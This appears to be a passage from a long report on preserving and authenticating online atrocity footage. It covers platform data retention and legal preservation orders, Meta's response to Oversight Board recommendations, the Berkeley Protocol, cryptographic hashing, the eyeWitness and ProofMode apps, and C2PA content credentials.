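Atrocity footage is a difficult case because most of its uploaders live outside Europe. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* states that the American parent company, not its Irish subsidiary, provides the service to users outside the European region. Requests about a Sudanese fighter's account therefore have to go to the United States, where the law requires a search warrant for the account's contents. Meta adds that a foreign authority may need to make a treaty request. A court will probably have to decide whether a European order can replace that procedure for a Sudanese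 account.

The main international agreement on preserving data is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, which the United States has joined. Each member must be able to order the quick preservation of stored data, for up to 90 days at a time. If another member asks, it must have the data preserved for at least 60 days while that country prepares a formal request to obtain them. The convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, including war crimes. A newer UN convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, provides for similar requests among the states that ratify it.

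The ICC and the UN mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar cannot use any of these instruments directly. According to the official EUR-Lex summary *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, the EU orders are for national judicial authorities, and only states can send requests under the conventions. The ICC can ask its member states to help preserve evidence, and a national prosecutor who has opened a case on the same events can then issue an order. This takes time and requires a state that is willing to investigate. The UN mechanisms depend on voluntary cooperation from states and companies.

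American law has the same gap. The Stored Communications Act, which prevented The Gambia from obtaining the Myanmar military's private messages, requires a company to preserve records only when an American authority asks, and then for 90 days, renewable once.

A few recent laws can require companies to keep data before a prosecutor asks for a specific file. Since 2024, US law has required companies that report child abuse images to the national clearing house to keep the reported material for a year. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for platforms to keep a dead child's data when a coroner is investigating the death. Neither law helps with atrocities, but both show that a legislature can make an event trigger the duty to preserve data.

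### What Meta agreed to

In its 2021 decision on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, the Oversight Board first recommended that Meta preserve evidence of grave abuses. In a case about a graphic video from Sudan, the Oversight Board (2022) urged Meta to prioritize a policy on "collection, preservation, and sharing" of such content.

The Oversight Board returned to the subject in 2023, after Meta referred a Facebook video that apparently showed Azerbaijani soldiers beating and mocking Armenian prisoners of war. Meta had left the video up with a warning label, and the Board agreed with that decision. While the case was open, the Swiss legal organisation TRIAL International argued in *How Meta should approach preserving content depicting potential war crimes* that a preservation policy should cover all the core crimes in the ICC's statute, not only war crimes.

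Meta's Oversight Board asked the company to preserve evidence of atrocity crimes and grave human rights violations and, where appropriate, share it with the competent authorities. It also asked Meta to publish rules on how preservation starts and ends, how long it lasts, who may request it and what protects users. Alexa Koenig pointed out in Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* that human rights groups had wanted something like this for years.

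Meta agreed in part in *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), promising a consistent approach to retaining potential evidence that would take account of requests from international courts and investigative bodies. It argued that its normal retention periods already left time for appeals and, in many cases, for investigators to seek the records. It promised only to keep talking to experts about sharing, citing "myriad legal, regulatory, and privacy challenges".

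A year later, Meta announced in the *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2024) that the work was finished. The most informative public description of the new approach is a single paragraph in Meta's (2024) update on its human rights review of Israel and Palestine. International courts and accountability mechanisms can ask Meta to keep data longer if it is relevant to their ongoing investigations.

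The approach Meta describes is narrower than the recommendation it answers. The consultancy BSR had advised Meta to find ways to store content that might help a "rightsholder", which would include a victim, in a future claim, even where no law required Meta to keep it. Meta's approach requires a request from a court that is already investigating. Victims such as Imad, the Syrian pharmacist who needed a deleted video for his asylum claim, cannot make a request, and neither can archives like Mnemonic. Meta still marked the recommendation as complete.

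The two recommendations from the Armenian case have the same status. In August 2026 Meta's public tracker, *Oversight Board recommendations*, listed both as implemented in part and complete, which by Meta's definition means that no more updates will follow. In its September decision on the Iranian videos, the Oversight Board objected that Meta had briefed it on the new approach but had published nothing to demonstrate it, although one of the two recommendations was to publish the protocol.

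Meta has given legal, privacy and security reasons for saying so little. Some secrecy may be sensible, since a commander who knew exactly what triggered preservation could try to avoid it. But publishing the retention period and an address for requests seems unlikely to help him, and it would help investigators at a small UN body.

### Retention rules that are public

Meta's general rules leave it a lot of freedom to decide how long to keep information. According to the copy of its privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, Meta decides case by case how long it needs information and sometimes keeps it "for an extended period of time". Its terms of service, in a copy ConductAtlas captured in September 2026, allow it to exceed its usual 90-day limit for deletion in order to investigate violations, defend itself, comply with a duty to preserve evidence, or meet a request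 from a judicial authority or government agency.

Meta preserves data for 90 days at the request of law enforcement, but only for official criminal investigations. The request must identify the account and specify the data, and Meta does not answer requests from anyone outside law enforcement. If the user deletes the content before a valid request arrives, Meta does not keep it for the police.

MediaLab, the American owner of the messaging app Kik, preserves all available account data for longer, 365 days after a police request, according to its *How can I get account information for one of your users*. That gives investigators four times as long to get a court order, but they still have to know which account they want.

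Companies sometimes keep removed content for much longer than they promise, as Facebook did with the Myanmar military's pages. Investigators cannot plan around this because they learn of it only afterwards.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company keeps | For how long | Who may obtain it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content regulation | A removal order, or removal by a company declared "exposed" | The post and related account data | 6 months, longer only during a legal challenge | Authorities dealing with terrorist offences; bodies hearing appeals | Set by each member state |
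| European Preservation Order | An order in a national criminal case | The data named in the order | 60 days, plus 30 | National authorities, with a further order | Up to 2% of turnover |
| Budapest Convention | Another member state's request | The data named in the request | At least 60 days | The requesting state, after a formal request | Depends on national law |
| Meta's rule for police | A request in a criminal investigation | Account records | 90 days | Police with the right legal papers | None in the rule itself |
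| Meta's approach for international courts | A request in an ongoing investigation | Relevant data | Not published | Not published | None |

### A video nobody asks about for fourteen months

Suppose a platform removes a shopkeeper's clip of a bombed market because a classifier mistakes it for terrorist propaganda, and fourteen months later a refugee describes the clip to war crimes investigators in Germany. Suppose also, as the case most favorable to preservation, that an authority has declared the platform "exposed", so the EU's six-month duty to keep removed content applies.

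| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The platform removes the clip and has to keep it |
| Month 6 | The duty ends and the platform may erase the file |
| Month 14 | The investigators hear of the clip, and a prosecutor can send a preservation order for the first time |
| Month 17 | That order runs out, unless the prosecutor has asked for the file itself in the meantime |

No law required the platform to keep the file between month 6 and month 14. If the platform erased the clip in month 7, the preservation order came too late to save it, and a request under the Budapest Convention would have come just as late. If the platform had removed the clip for graphic violence instead, the unprotected period would have begun on day 1.

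If the refugee had spoken in month 5, the prosecutor could have secured the clip with a single order, though the company might have objected that it was keeping the file only for terrorism cases. The existing rules are useful to police who are already looking for someone, but much less useful for a bombing that nobody investigates until the survivors reach another country.

In the original case, the file could have survived in three ways. The shopkeeper might have challenged the removal in court and got the retention period extended, which is unlikely for someone living under bombardment. The platform might have chosen to keep the file. If the platform was Facebook, the ICC might have asked Meta in the first months after the attack to keep the file longer.

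The last of these is the only arrangement designed for such footage, and it would work only if Meta accepts broad requests. The ICC did not know the clip existed, so it would have had to ask for everything Meta removed from that town in that week. Meta refuses police requests that are "overly broad or vague", and it has not said whether it applies the same test to an international court.

Fourteen months is not an unusually long delay. About as much time passed between the first execution video in the Al-Werfalli case and the ICC's warrant, and that investigation was quick. The ICC convicted Ali Kushayb more than twenty years after his crimes. If removal itself triggered a duty to keep content for a year or two, the shopkeeper's clip would be saved, and archives and prosecutors would have time to request what they need. That duty would not by itself preserve the footage until a trial as late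 as Kushayb's.

### The data-protection objection

European data-protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than their purpose requires. Removed posts contain a lot of personal data, including protesters' faces, naked or injured bodies, and uploaders' IP addresses, and most of it has no value as evidence. In 2020 a Facebook representative told Human Rights Watch that "legislative restrictions on data retention" allowed the company to hold removed content only for a certain time. To keep its own preservation requirement proportionate, the EU limited it to six months, and in 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that had made telecoms companies store everyone's connection records for up to two years. A rule that made platforms keep every removed post for a decade might well be struck down too.

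The privacy objection is much weaker against a duty with a stated purpose. Privacy law does not require a company to erase data that another law obliges it to keep, and since 2022 the EU's terrorist-content regulation has obliged companies to keep removed posts for six months. Lawmakers who accept that rule can hardly argue that keeping removed posts about genocide for any period, however short, would violate privacy. They could also limit the duty to a place and a time. The EU already lets an authority declare a company "exposed" to terrorist content, and an authority could likewise declare that removed posts from El Fasher after 26 October 2025 must be kept.

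European law does not necessarily apply to a Sudanese user whose contract is with an American company. Meta's terms already let it keep content to investigate violations and defend itself, so privacy cannot be its only reason for leaving victims out.

Deciding who gets to see the files is a harder problem. Mnemonic's worry about hostile governments applies to companies too, because any government with a valid order can ask for a preserved video and the account data identifying its uploader. Meta checks whether each request is consistent with human rights standards and usually tells users before it discloses their data, but it can change these policies.

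Laws that require companies to keep removed files would protect evidence better if they specified who may use the files and for what purposes, as the EU did when it limited their use to appeals and terrorism cases. Adding atrocity crimes to the EU's list would be a small amendment, and it would remove the doubt about whether a war crimes prosecutor may use files that a company already holds. It would not cover files removed for graphic violence, which need a separate preservation duty. The list would also have to include defence lawyers and international courts, or the ICC would still need a willing state to obtain the files.

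A duty to keep only what companies take down would not cover posts that users delete themselves. This would protect someone who removes a video before passing a checkpoint and has a strong claim to have it erased, but it would also let a fighter wipe his own account before the platform acts. Police can prevent the fighter from doing so only if the company receives their request first.

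## Proving a file is genuine: the Berkeley Protocol, capture apps and content credentials

Even when a platform or an archive has kept a video, a court still needs proof that it is genuine. Investigators usually gather this proof after they find the video online. A phone or camera can also record some of it in the file during filming, but few people who have filmed atrocities had tools that do this.

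### Checking a clip that is already online

The best-known guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at Berkeley. OHCHR published the final version in 2022. The protocol divides an investigation into six stages and leaves the choice of software to investigators. It is not binding on any court. Suppose a UN investigator is investigating the market bombing, and the shopkeeper's clip is still online.

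An investigator following the Berkeley Protocol begins with an online inquiry. She writes down what she wants to find out, what she knows and what she only assumes. She searches in every relevant language, and notes what kind of material might clear a suspect as well as what might incriminate one. She records the search that led her to a clip, but need not log every result. Her results will be skewed, because people film a bombed market far more often than a rape, and women who share a male relative's phone may not post about abuse.

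Before downloading the clip, she makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant, seems reliable and is safe to open, and of what duties she takes on by keeping it. She also judges how likely the platform is to remove it. OHCHR warns that graphic material, which can be the strongest evidence, is among the most likely to be removed. If she expects a takedown, she should save the best version she has found and look for a better one later.

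An investigator collecting an online video for use in court should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated screenshot of the whole page. She should also save the video file, the uploader's name, the upload time and any comments that help explain the clip. She records who collected the material, along with the IP address and any false identity she used. Then she computes a cryptographic hash of the video.

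Preservation means keeping one copy unaltered and doing all work on duplicates. Specialists recommend at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place. Because disks decay, the archive should regularly recompute the hashes of a random sample of its files.

Verification covers the source, the file and the content. The investigator looks for the earliest copy but can only call it the "first copy found online", since the platform may have removed an earlier one or people may have shared the clip privately first. She reads the uploader's other posts to see whether he seems to be in the town and has links to a party in the war. She checks the file for signs of editing, though the platform has probably stripped its metadata. Then she compares the minaret, shop signs, shadows and weather in the clip with independent records. OHCHR does not reject a clip just because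 its author is unknown, since there are other ways to authenticate it, but the ICC judges whom the Swansea researchers interviewed cared a good deal about the source.

In the final stage, analysis, she uses the clip to learn something new. She might identify the bomb from a fragment, or map the attack alongside others that week to see whether the air force was repeatedly hitting markets. Each finding raises new questions, so she goes back to searching.

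A defence expert can retrace every step of the method, which is its main strength. The main drawback is the labour it takes, so archives verify only a small share of what they hold. Writing in the ICC Forum in 2020, Aronson and Piracés expected software to filter and tag large collections and people to judge authenticity. AI models can now do more of the routine comparison, but a court will still want a person who can answer questions about the result.

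### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns any file into a 256-bit code. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit when stored on a computer, but the code for the first begins 2cf24dba and the code for the second begins 185f8db3. Comparing the codes doesn't reveal that the inputs were almost the same.

When someone uploads a phone video, the platform decodes it and compresses it again, usually in several sizes so that it plays on slow connections. Each version has its own hash, different from the original's.

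| File | Same hash as the investigator's download? |
|---|---|
| Her own copy, opened in court ten years later | Yes, if nobody has changed it |
| The original on the shopkeeper's phone | No, because the platform compressed the video again |
| The same post, downloaded in a smaller size | No, because each size is a separate file |
| A copy that a news channel re-uploaded | No, because the platform compressed it once more |

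If an investigator downloads a deepfake, the hash recorded at collection will still match in court. In its discussion of preservation, the Berkeley Protocol uses "authenticity" to mean that a file has not changed since collection, and a footnote warns that the word has a different meaning in law. A prosecutor who tells judges that the hash proves a video authentic is therefore correct only in the preservation sense.

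If she later finds the shopkeeper and the original file, the hashes will not match, and a defence lawyer could present this as a sign of tampering. An expert would have to explain the compression and compare the two videos frame by frame.

A hash also needs a trustworthy date. An archive that could alter a file could also alter its recorded hash, so the Syrian Archive gets a time stamp from an outside company. Starling Lab, the Stanford research group, registers hashes on blockchains, which are public ledgers stored across many computers and very hard to change. In 2022, Starling Lab and the company Hala Systems used such methods for a submission to the ICC prosecutor about attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine.

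A dated hash becomes more useful as AI improves. If a third party time-stamped a clip's hash in 2015, nobody can plausibly claim that a 2026 model generated the clip. Skeptics could still claim that somebody staged or misdated the scene before then.

### How eyeWitness seals a recording

The International Bar Association started the eyeWitness to Atrocities project in 2011 because amateur footage was having little effect in court. The project's app came out for Android phones in 2015 and resembles an ordinary camera.

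During filming, the app records GPS coordinates, the date and time, the phone's movement, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. Someone who faked the GPS signal would also have to fake matching cell tower and Wi-Fi data. The app computes a hash and keeps the file in a secure gallery. When the witness uploads the recording, the system computes a second hash and compares it with the first. If they match, nobody changed the file on the way. The server then encrypts the file and logs everyone who opens it.

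This closes the gap between phone and download that the UN investigator could not close. A lawyer can still question the phone, the software and what the recording shows, so the International Bar Association's president is wrong to include "challenged" when describing evidence that "cannot be altered or challenged" in *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*. The entry *eyeWitness to Atrocities* in a directory of documentation tools lists the app as closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect its code. According to Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*, parties to a trial may ask for documents that explain how such software works, and a refusal could make the evidence inadmissible.

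### The 2018 trial in eastern Congo

A court first admitted images from the app in a case about attacks on Lumenje and Kamananga, two villages in South Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), a rebel group, carried out the attacks in May 2012. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) gives a death toll of 48.

A mobile military court tried two FDLR commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje and Evariste Nizeyimana, in August and September 2018 in Kalehe, near the villages. On 21 September the judges convicted both men of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life in prison. *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* reports that the judges also found them guilty of looting and burning as war crimes, and awarded damages from $5,000 for burning to $25,000 for a murder. The judges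 rejected the victims' claim against the Congolese state, so any payment depended on the two men's own assets.

In July 2017 one of the victims' lawyers filmed evidence of mass graves in the villages. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* says that the investigators used the app to strengthen the footage's value as evidence, and that the court saw an extract. Guy Mushiata of TRIAL International recalled that the atmosphere in the room "switched dramatically" when the extract was shown.

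A recording made five years after the killings could support villagers' accounts of where the dead lay, but it could not show who had killed them or that the two defendants were in command. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) nevertheless calls the footage "central to the convictions". The law firm had worked on the app from the start. Wendy Betts, then the app's director, was more cautious in TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019), saying such material "cannot stand alone in a trial" and needs supporting testimony and documents.

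Her view is more convincing. A hundred victims took part in the proceedings, and for crimes against humanity the prosecution also had to prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which pictures of graves alone cannot prove. The organisations involved have written much more about the app than about the witnesses, so it is hard to tell whether the judges would have convicted without the images. Lawyers writing about the case in Just Security also raise a question of fairness, because a defendant needs someone with the technical knowledge to challenge such evidence.

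By June 2025 people had recorded more than 85,000 items with the app, and eyeWitness had sent 104 dossiers to international bodies, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025). The only criminal conviction listed there came from the Congo trial. The four Ukrainian court cases were not war crimes trials. Three concerned compensation for damaged buildings in Kharkiv, and in the fourth a taxpayer argued that a bombing had destroyed the documents it needed to file on time.

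### ProofMode and the witness's control

Alimardani and Rigot recommend ProofMode and Tella, apps that let witnesses encrypt their recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. ProofMode is open-source software from the Guardian Project, which builds privacy tools, and it works alongside the phone's ordinary camera. It computes a hash of each picture or video, writes details such as time, place and device to a separate file, and signs the evidence with a key on the phone.

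ProofMode lets the witness leave out the location and decide who gets the separate metadata file, but only she can account for the recording until she gives it to somebody else. A court may have nobody to ask if she dies or goes into hiding. With eyeWitness, staff in London can explain to a court how the file reached their server and who opened it.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are provenance data that cameras, editing programs and AI generators can attach to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the standard for them.

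Suppose a photojournalist photographs the ruined market with a camera that supports content credentials. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which device made it and when. It then signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate connects the key to the camera's maker, so anyone can use free software to check that the signature is valid and that the picture still matches its hash. The signature links the picture to the camera but does not normally identify the photographer, and it cannot show that a caption is true.

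If she crops and brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest, signed with the software company's key. The new manifest lists the changes, refers back to the camera's manifest, and contains a hash of the edited version. A viewer can then see that a camera took the picture and that someone later cropped it. Such a record would have helped with the Iranian protest videos that people sharpened with AI, because it could have shown both the real recording and the alteration. Alimardani and Rigot want this kind of history because it would weaken the assumption that any use of AI makes an image fake.

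A picture's recorded history usually ends when the photographer posts it, because most platforms discard the manifest with the other metadata. Even if a platform kept the manifest, the recompressed picture would no longer match the hash. To preserve the history, the platform would have to add a signed manifest stating that it had compressed the file, as an editing program would. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a viewer on Instagram or X saw no verifiable provenance, even if the photographer's camera had signed the picture.

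*Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, recommends "durable" credentials. These add an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, which works like a perceptual hash, so that software can find a lost manifest in an online store. A fingerprint shows only that two pictures look alike, so someone still has to check whether the posted version differs in a detail that matters, such as a badge on a uniform. According to Fstoppers, platforms have only partly implemented durable credentials.

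### How many files carry credentials in 2026

Leica and Nikon began supporting the standard in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Support is concentrated in expensive models. In July 2025, Sony announced the first camcorder that signs video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*.

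Phones matter more for atrocity evidence. PetaPixel criticised Samsung because its Galaxy S25 phones added content credentials only to photos edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10, which came out later in 2025, attaches them to every photo its own camera app takes. Few of the world's phones do this yet, and most atrocity footage is video rather than photos.

According to Wikipedia's *Content Credentials*, the BBC, Canada's CBC and other news organisations attach credentials to their work, and LinkedIn began displaying them in 2024. In July 2026 C2PA announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. This could matter for wars like Sudan's, where fighters and witnesses use TikTok, but only if the platform keeps credentials on uploaded videos and shows them to viewers.

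C2PA (2026) claims that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have "live applications" of the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026) gives the same number for its whole membership, so the claim probably counts organisations that have joined, whether or not they use the standard. *C2PA content credentials*, by IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for news, measures use directly. IPTC's crawler found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images. The share rose from 0.09 per cent in May 2026 to 0.22 per cent by July, but that is a rise of only about a dozen pictures.

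### Witnesses who cannot use the tools

Mnemonic's archives hold roughly 350 times as many items as people have recorded with eyeWitness. About two thirds of the eyeWitness items come from Ukraine, where the government wants Russian crimes documented. According to *Mass atrocities?*, eyeWitness prefers to work with local groups that already document crimes, which improves the footage but leaves out people who happen to be in a market when a bomb falls. Killers, who filmed most of the footage from El Fasher, will not use such an app either.

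A few sealed recordings could still help verify many unsealed ones. If one trained volunteer films the crater and the minaret with eyeWitness an hour after the strike, investigators can compare the shopkeeper's clip with footage whose date and place are reliable. CIR used dated satellite images the same way in El Fasher.

Recording this data also endangers witnesses, because the secret police could use the same coordinates as a court to establish where a witness stood. The International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice* (2025) describes protections that let users submit anonymously, change the app's icon, and quickly uninstall the app with everything in it. But if a witness deletes the app at a checkpoint before uploading her recording, the evidence is lost, and during a blackout like Iran's she may have no way to upload it.

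Content credentials pose a different risk because they are embedded in the file and shared with everyone who receives it. The standard allows a manifest to include a small image of an earlier version, so if a witness blurs a protester's face before posting, careless software could still publish the unblurred face. It would be safer to keep the signed original private and post a blurred copy without credentials, but then the public could not check the copy.

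### When unsigned footage looks suspect

If credentials become common, people may start to distrust pictures that lack them. Assuming fakes never carry a camera's signature, viewers have more reason to suspect an unsigned picture as more real pictures are signed.

| Share of real pictures that reach viewers with credentials | Chance that a picture without them is fake |
|---|---|
| 0.22% | Just over 50% |
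| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% |

At the level IPTC measured, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. At 80 per cent, a viewer could reasonably suspect an unsigned picture from Berlin. For a picture from a besieged town, the viewer would need to consider the share of pictures from that town that reach viewers signed. If that share is 2 per cent, the chance that an unsigned picture is fake remains just over 50 per cent. Few viewers would make that adjustment, and a government that wanted to deny an attack could point to the missing signature, a new form of the liar's dividend.

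Phone makers apply content credentials differently, which makes a missing credential harder to interpret. When PetaPixel tested the Galaxy S25, an unmarked photo was supposed to be one that nobody had edited with AI. On a Pixel 10, an unmarked photo from the camera app has lost its credentials at some point. Someone who sees a photo on X usually doesn't know which phone took it, and so can't tell what the missing credential means.

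This fear concerns the future, and it applies less to courts than to the public. The ICC judges who refused to require expert reports in the Duterte case are unlikely to insist on content credentials that most witnesses cannot produce.

### What a valid signature cannot rule out

A signed or sealed file can show a staged scene. A fighter in El Fasher made captives say at gunpoint that they were all militants, and a sealed recording of this would have passed every technical test. Someone could also point a signing camera at a screen playing an AI-generated video, and the camera would sign the recording because it did record that light. The eyeWitness app records the location, so a forger using it would at least have to take the screen to the place where the attack supposedly happened.

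Signing systems can also fail. According to Wikipedia, Nikon had to revoke certificates after it emerged that people could combine other images with authentic photos and still get a valid signature. Revocation stops the forgeries from passing as authentic, but it can also cast doubt on genuine pictures signed with the same certificates. A photographer who relied on the signature would then have to prove her pictures genuine by the slower methods of the Berkeley Protocol.
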